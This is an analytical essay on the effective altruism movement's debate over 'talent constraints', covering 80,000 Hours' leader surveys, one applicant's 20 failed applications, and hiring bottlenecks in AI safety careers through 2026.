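Another explanation is that candidates for the same job may differ enormously. 80,000 Hours illustrated this with three candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, each of whom would take up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. After subtracting that, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate's output is only 36 per cent higher than the runner-up's, but the net gain is five times as large. The employer can therefore prize the person it hired and have little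 reason to want the others, even though all three are capable. (The remaining explanation was the one from October, that keeping someone avoids the cost of finding a replacement.)

80,000 Hours still took the answers as evidence that leaders valued recent hires very highly, plausibly above a donation of $100,000 or more a year. But it also noted that the roughly 20 organisations had only about 20 to 40 openings a year between them, and that they typically accepted fewer than 10 per cent of applicants, sometimes far fewer. It said nobody should plan a career around getting one of those jobs.

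80,000 Hours also drafted a replacement question, in which a genie offers the respondent either a new applicant or a sum of money for whichever causes the respondent chooses. The applicant would be better than the next-best candidate by as much as the last hire had seemed to be. This question would fix several faults, though 80,000 Hours admitted that a more convoluted question can make the answers less reliable. Behar preferred to drop the exercise and ask employers to rate how hard they found it to fill a role, on a scale of 1 to 5.

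The 2019 leader survey used a clearer scale for talent constraint. According to *A naive analysis*, a score of 1 meant that an organisation could hire many outstanding candidates if it chose to, or if it had the capacity or the money. A score of 5 meant that it couldn't get any of the people it needed to grow. The typical score was 3, compared with 1 out of 5 for funding. This is some evidence against the view that limited capacity was the only problem, because an organisation with many outstanding applicants but no capacity to hire them should have given itself a 1.

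### What applicants found

In early 2019 a pseudonymous writer published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an account of 20 applications that led to no offers. The writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The applications included research, grantmaking and operations posts at Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups and events. The writer dropped three of the applications, one employer decided to hire nobody, and one application was for a grant.

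The hours listed for each application add up to 298, or about seven and a half working weeks. The writer guessed that searching for jobs, choosing among them and looking into visas would roughly double that. A two-day trial for a post as chief of staff to William MacAskill took 32 hours, and two work tests for a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute took 50. Employers paid for some of the applicant's time in four of the 20 applications. The applicant seems to have reached the final stage for five jobs, so several employers evidently saw them as a serious candidate.

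The writer felt that the movement had said something like "we need people, because money is no longer the problem", and then, 20 applications later, that it had meant capable people, "Not you." The writer stressed that nobody had literally said this. With better information about the competition, the writer believed, they would have chosen more carefully and looked at other careers earlier, or at least felt less like a "total loser".

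One applicant's year can't show how often this happens. The writer knew several people with similar records who had each applied for at least five jobs without an offer, but people who fail are more likely to discuss it with each other. A commenter under the post received three offers from seven applications. Only one was for a full-time job, on the same research programme that had rejected the writer. The account does show that top marks, publications and commitment were not enough, even over 20 applications, and that applying was expensive.

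Figures from employers show that the competition was general. *A naive analysis* collected several:

- Open Philanthropy wanted five research analysts in 2018. It received more than 100 strong applications from people who shared its aims, interviewed 59 of them, offered 17 a three-month trial and hired five.
- The Effective Altruism Foundation received 66 applications within two weeks for two posts. It interviewed ten people, offered four a trial and hired two, or 3 per cent of those who applied.
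- Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, had about 2,000 applications for 15 to 20 places, up from 140 the year before.

Open Philanthropy's case is more informative than an acceptance rate alone because the employer described the candidates as strong and thought several of those it rejected might do well there in future. It also couldn't tell which analysts would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Some of the rejections may therefore have been mistakes, and finding out which would have been expensive.

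The crowding seems to have continued. The July 2025 Forum post *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* describes about 25 applications since January, all for roles with hundreds of candidates, including one with more than 1,200.

### How far the two kinds of evidence fit together

*A naive analysis* concluded from the hiring rounds that several organisations were not talent constrained, contrary to 80,000 Hours' claims. In comments attached to the essay, a reader objected that it tested one claim with two kinds of evidence, surveys of what employers say about a shortage and applicants' rejection rates.

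Employers can value their staff highly and still reject good applicants. This can happen when openings are limited or when the best candidate is much stronger than the next. The evidence on operations work conflicts more directly. In 2018, leaders named it as one of their own organisations' most common needs, but the 2019 applicant reached the final stage for three posts in research operations and project management without receiving an offer. The organisations may have needed more experienced people, or the shortage may already have eased. 80,000 Hours later marked its article on the operations bottleneck as somewhat out of date because the job market had changed.

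Even where employers' answers and applicants' results are compatible, they can't both support the conclusion many readers had drawn, that one more good applicant was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the comments on the 2018 survey, AGB (apparently the Alex of the other discussion) gave an example. Candidate A would produce $500,000 of value a year in a job, and candidate B $400,000. If A takes the job and B finds equally useful work elsewhere, the world gains the full $500,000. If B ends up unemployed, or returns to an ordinary job and donates little, A has added only about $100,000. Someone in A's position who could instead donate $150,000 a year should take the job in the first situation and earn to give in the second.

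AGB had once assumed that people like B would find equally valuable work, but now thought it more likely than not that they wouldn't. AGB based this partly on private knowledge of who was failing to get junior jobs, which nobody else could check. Still, the rejections make AGB's view more plausible, and an extra applicant adds less value as the number of good candidates grows. The applicants' results are therefore a good reason to discount the survey figures heavily for junior generalist posts.

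AI safety is harder to judge. According to *A naive analysis*, Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote in 2017 that most AI policy work would have to wait for more progress in disentanglement research, and that until then even "extremely talented people" would be unable to contribute directly. If Flynn was right, a shortage of one rare skill was creating a surplus of people with other skills, because they had nothing to work on yet. An employer in that position would report a severe talent constraint and still turn away most applicants.

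None of the three hiring rounds or the medical graduate's 20 applications was for a technical AI safety research role. The commenter with three offers had studied machine learning for 175 hours in connection with an application to OpenAI's fellowship programme, which OpenAI rejected, but that is only one case. The rejections are strong evidence against a general shortage of clever, committed people, but they barely weaken the claim that technical safety researchers were scarce. In these surveys, that claim rests largely on the guesses of 18 leaders.

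## How career advice changed, especially for AI safety

80,000 Hours soon admitted that its vocabulary had caused trouble, but it was slower to change the pages readers were using. 80,000 Hours (2019) drafted its annual review for 2018 in December, a month after Todd's correction, and published it the following May. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* lists having "contributed to confusion in the community by using the term 'talent gaps'" among the errors for 2018, and refers readers to Todd's correction. 80,000 Hours classed this as a smaller mistake, along with its excessive trust in the survey figures.

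### Whether the correction reached readers

Arden Koehler, then a contract writer for 80,000 Hours who later joined its staff, thought the correction had come late. In *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations*, Koehler (2019) wrote that the confusion was already widespread when Todd's post appeared, and that the post "didn't help as much as 80,000 Hours might have hoped". Koehler gave no figures, but was responding to the medical graduate's account of 20 failed applications, published after the correction.

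Koehler explained that 80,000 Hours had been addressing two audiences at once. It had started talking about talent gaps partly because many outsiders thought effective altruism was all about earning to give. Some readers who had never believed this concluded that earning to give was a bad option for almost everyone. 80,000 Hours had also begun to write more for people in mid-career, which may have discouraged younger readers. Koehler told them that most people early in their careers would need considerable time to build the right career capital for the roles 80,000 Hours promoted most.

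The next day, 17 April, a commenter called lexande complained that 80,000 Hours kept announcing that its old posts had misled people while leaving those posts up, sometimes without a note. One was the 2015 talent gap article, which the site still linked from a research overview marked "start here". On 18 April a staff member posting as HowieL added the warning to that article and told the thread that the complaint had prompted it. Robert Wiblin, also of 80,000 Hours, had just cited the warning in a reply, apparently without realising it was new.

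Wiblin accepted that the 2015 article and the correction, published three years apart, offered different views. lexande had also said that the correction "largely contradicts" an article on high-impact careers, which offered "almost all graduates" at least one good option among research, policy, non-profits, niches for unusual strengths and, failing those, earning to give. Wiblin called this an exaggeration and saw a shift in emphasis, because the correction was meant to show how many people would struggle to enter a priority path quickly. He is right that the two can both be true, since a graduate may have a good option somewhere and still have little chance of getting the most competitive jobs. But someone who read only the older article would not have learned that their chance of getting those jobs might be small.

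80,000 Hours had hundreds of old pages and too few staff to maintain them. The equivalent of two full-time staff worked on content, one of them mainly on the podcast. The organisation planned to add an automatic warning to old articles, which Wiblin preferred to deleting them. An undergraduate in the thread, who had otherwise found the career guide helpful, said a drawback was having to read a page and then disregard it.

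lexande's more serious objection was about people who plan around a shortage. A field that needed people in 2019 might be crowded with qualified candidates five to ten years later, just as those who had trained for it began to apply. Koehler replied that someone working towards a job in AI policy, for example, would probably still be close to the best place to be, and that a field filling up is good news because more people are working on the problem. lexande answered with a harder case, in which someone spends five to ten years preparing for operations work at an effective altruist organisation, finds the field full, and is worse off than if they had never seen the advice. lexande argued that 80,000 Hours also owed something to the individuals who trusted it. Koehler's second point is true of the field, but it doesn't help the person who arrives after the jobs have gone. 80,000 Hours said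 it took its responsibility to users seriously but did not expect to agree with lexande on many of the other points.

### Jobs outside the movement

Todd had warned that readers thought too much about jobs at effective altruist organisations. 80,000 Hours (2020) said in its review of 2019, published the following April, that this was still happening and that its own communication may have been partly to blame. It had noticed the problem in 2018 and written a post about it (probably Todd's correction that November), but one post had not been enough.

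80,000 Hours thought it should have written more short posts on the subject and discussed it on the podcast. It had since recorded some episodes about it and expanded its job board, almost entirely with jobs outside the movement's organisations. These changes are the most clearly connected to the correction, because 80,000 Hours made them to solve a problem its earlier post hadn't solved. It did not report whether readers then applied more widely.

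### Entry standards and emphasis in AI safety

Readers need to know how good they must be at a skill, as well as which skills are needed. In early 2018 some leading people in AI safety told 80,000 Hours that a future technical researcher should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so PhD programmes in machine learning. By the end of the year, 80,000 Hours' career review had put the standard at the top ten. If programmes are of similar size, more than three times as many people would meet the second standard.

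Some people 80,000 Hours had advised in 2017 were following its older recommendations, and it was not confident enough in the new ones to tell them to switch. It was reassured that most of them were in machine learning graduate study, which is also good preparation for AI policy, engineering and earning to give. It said it should have researched the right profile before advising anyone, and planned to do more such research in 2019. It did not connect this plan to the confusion over talent gaps, though the plan addresses the same weakness.

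Readers had also overestimated how much 80,000 Hours cared about AI. In early 2020 a staff member informally polled several highly engaged members of the movement and compared their answers with colleagues' answers. The members thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to its other priorities for the long-term future, two to five times more highly than it did. They also thought it wanted about twice as much of the movement's labour to go into AI as it actually wanted. The poll was small, but the respondents knew the organisation well, and casual readers may have been further off.

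80,000 Hours decided against the obvious remedy, a post saying that most people in the movement should not work on AI, because a similar post about earning to give had spread as a much stronger message than it intended. Another overreaction would be harmful, since AI safety was still its top priority. Instead it released an interview with Ben Garfinkel about concerns with the movement's focus on AI, and published broader lists of problems and careers. It had been considering several of these steps before the poll. By July 2022, 80,000 Hours thought its recent content had more likely understated than overstated how important it considered AI, so even these moderate steps may have gone too far.

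### Todd's accounts in 2020 and 2021

In a 2020 podcast interview with Koehler, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd described the movement's needs as a series of stages. At first it needed money. After Open Philanthropy and other large donors arrived, it needed talented people willing to work on whatever seemed most pressing. Todd thought that by 2020 it mainly needed specialist skills and the capacity to find, train and manage people. A new graduate with no particular skills might find it a little harder to get a job than in 2016.

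This history makes the 2018 post look less like only a clarification. If the movement had been short of able generalists for a while, readers who took "talent gap" to mean such a shortage were roughly right about 2016, but wrong about 2019.

Todd told Koehler that 80,000 Hours should probably stop using the term "talent constraint", but he still argued that people were important. He said that someone who cares about a neglected problem can find a paid job in government or academia and work on it there, even if the movement has no money for them, so an extra person may achieve more than an extra $100,000. Koehler pointed out that this argument was about labour in general and had little to do with specific skills, and also thought it had limits because jobs dealing with neglected problems are hard to find. Todd replied that a motivated person can sometimes steer an ordinary academic or government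 job towards the problem.

Todd's example of a specific shortage was technical AI safety research. DeepMind, OpenAI and some non-profits had money to hire, and anyone above a certain standard could usually get a job. He repeated his 2015 argument that money cannot quickly produce people who care about the problem. He thought that campaigns and fellowships would take time to help. His example depends on where the standard lies, which 80,000 Hours had found hard to establish.

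In July 2021 Todd thought funding had again outgrown the number of people, mainly because of rising technology shares and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders planned to give away most of their wealth. In an update for 80,000 Hours, he estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion, $16.5 billion of it from FTX, and that the effective altruism movement had about 7,400 active members.

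He illustrated the surplus with partly invented numbers. In his example, the movement had $10 billion and 2,500 people in 2015, and its donors employed 30 per cent of them at $100,000 each. Salaries would cost $75 million a year, and the fund could pay out 2 per cent, or $200 million, a year indefinitely, leaving $125 million. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, salaries would cost $225 million and the fund could pay out $1 billion, leaving $775 million.

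Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value in a crash. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and 80,000 Hours later said it deeply regretted presenting its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a model of earning to give. Removing $16.5 billion from Todd's illustration cuts the 2021 surplus to $445 million a year, still well above the 2015 figure. But this result depends heavily on assuming that donors employ only 30 per cent of members, and it covers the whole movement, not just AI safety. Todd noted separately that AI safety had taken longer to absorb money than biosecurity, where a professional community already existed.

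Todd argued that the surplus made researchers who can think of big new projects, managers and entrepreneurs who can run them, and grantmakers who can judge them more valuable. For him to prefer another donor to another suitable person in one of these roles, the donor would typically have to give more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million. For junior and supporting roles, the range was $400,000 to $4 million a year.

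These sums are at least as startling as the survey figures that 80,000 Hours had told readers not to rely on, but Todd now gave the odds as well. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a leading role would have an expected value of $300,000 to $2 million a year. He estimated that employers advertised about 240 supporting roles a year in the top problem areas, and that perhaps 1,000 members were early in their careers and looking for such jobs. A commenter on Koehler's article had asked for figures like these in 2019. Todd again advised everyone to have a backup plan. He attributed the change in needs to the growth in funding, and did not credit the 2018 correction with any of this.

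### What AI safety lacked in 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours turned most of its attention to AI in 2025. Its article *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organization would do little or no research into careers in other areas. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. 80,000 Hours thought companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, and that too few people were working on the risks. It said it still didn't think everyone trying to do good should work on AI, a much milder version of the message it had withheld in 2020.

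80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) drew on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. It said the field needed research managers, who must know something about safety research but need not be great researchers. The field also lacked founders, communicators, executives who had run teams of 30 or more, and people happy to do operations and other support work. Todd's 2018 profiles had put field-defining researchers first, whereas this list is mostly people who enable others to do research.

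MATS Research reached a similar conclusion after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but too few senior people were available to supervise them. A group with five senior researchers who can each mentor three juniors has room for only 15 until it finds another mentor, however much money it has. Employers therefore wanted people who could work almost unsupervised from the start. The interviewees also wanted people with "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and judge how much to attempt, and policy staff who had worked in government.

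Many expected AI to make this worse for beginners. Experienced engineers could spot and correct bad AI-written code, while junior ones often accepted it. Employers thought they would need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. The study summarizes impressions and draws on fewer interviews about policy than about technical work. Because MATS trains the junior researchers the study describes, the finding that many of them will struggle to get hired is more credible than a finding of strong demand for them would have been.

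*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security postings on 80,000 Hours' job board, up to March 2026. The board tags each posting with the main skills the job requires.

| Skill | All posts (3,654) | AI companies (645) | Leadership posts (349) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37.1% | 8.6% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% | 2.9% |
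| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | not given | 52.4% |

The figures show what employers advertised for, which may differ from what they found hard to get. Research is the most common tag, yet MATS describes junior researchers as plentiful. The board also omits jobs that employers fill privately, probably including many senior ones.

None of these three sources quantifies a shortage of money. 80,000 Hours wrote that plenty of funding was available for new organisations, especially companies working on security or on interpretability (the study of how AI models work inside). MATS Research said supervision limited growth even where funding existed. But money still matters to the organisations that train people, even if it isn't the field's main bottleneck. MATS also said it could not run its coming programmes without grants from Coefficient Giving and two other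 funders, and it was asking for donations.

### The dispute over strong candidates

The old confusion came up again on the EA Forum in February 2026. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why roles attracted hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials if the problems were so neglected, and why organisations with money did not create more jobs. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, replied with two points Todd had made by 2020. He said that applicants with great credentials often lacked the particular skills or AI safety background a role required, and that a problem can need more people even when organisations lack the management capacity to take them on.

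Nick replied that if management was the bottleneck, funders should spend more on middle managers and training. Nick thought an urgent field should hire as technology companies had during the pandemic, when they hired fast and accepted people who were not yet a perfect fit. Another commenter countered that an organisation that hires too many people can spend more than its results justify.

Others cared more about how 80,000 Hours described the situation. One compared 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The restaurant could keep advertising if it said that only the first 50 would be served. Barnes's answer doesn't address this complaint, which is about what people expect before they apply.

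A commenter, Alex Parry, suspected that employers were partly causing the shortage by preferring candidates with a couple of years in effective altruist jobs to those with much longer management experience elsewhere. *New talent is coming to AI safety* offers some support. It draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field, who averaged 15 years' experience, and seven people involved in hiring. One employer received 670 applications for one post, yet some posts stayed open for months. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some interviewees described employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk the wrong hire.

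Most of the professionals had come forward after an earlier article on the subject, so people with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented. Employers also had some reason for caution, since one found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials. Finding people is also a problem. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours said that about half the people hired through its searches had never been in its database.

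In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on its job board. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) attributes the decision to faster AI progress and calls the situation "all-hands-on-deck". About 88 per cent of the board's users since the 2025 shift had clicked only or mostly on AI-related roles. The board kept junior jobs in the other areas, largely because people might learn skills there that they could later use on AI.

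Some people objected that they were better suited to other causes. The job board's manager replied that fit usually depends on the type of role, since every area needs operations, strategy and communications. That may be true of the work, but in February Barnes had said that strong applicants were being turned down partly because they lacked a background in AI safety. An experienced charity manager who follows the new advice will still have to persuade employers who screen for that background.
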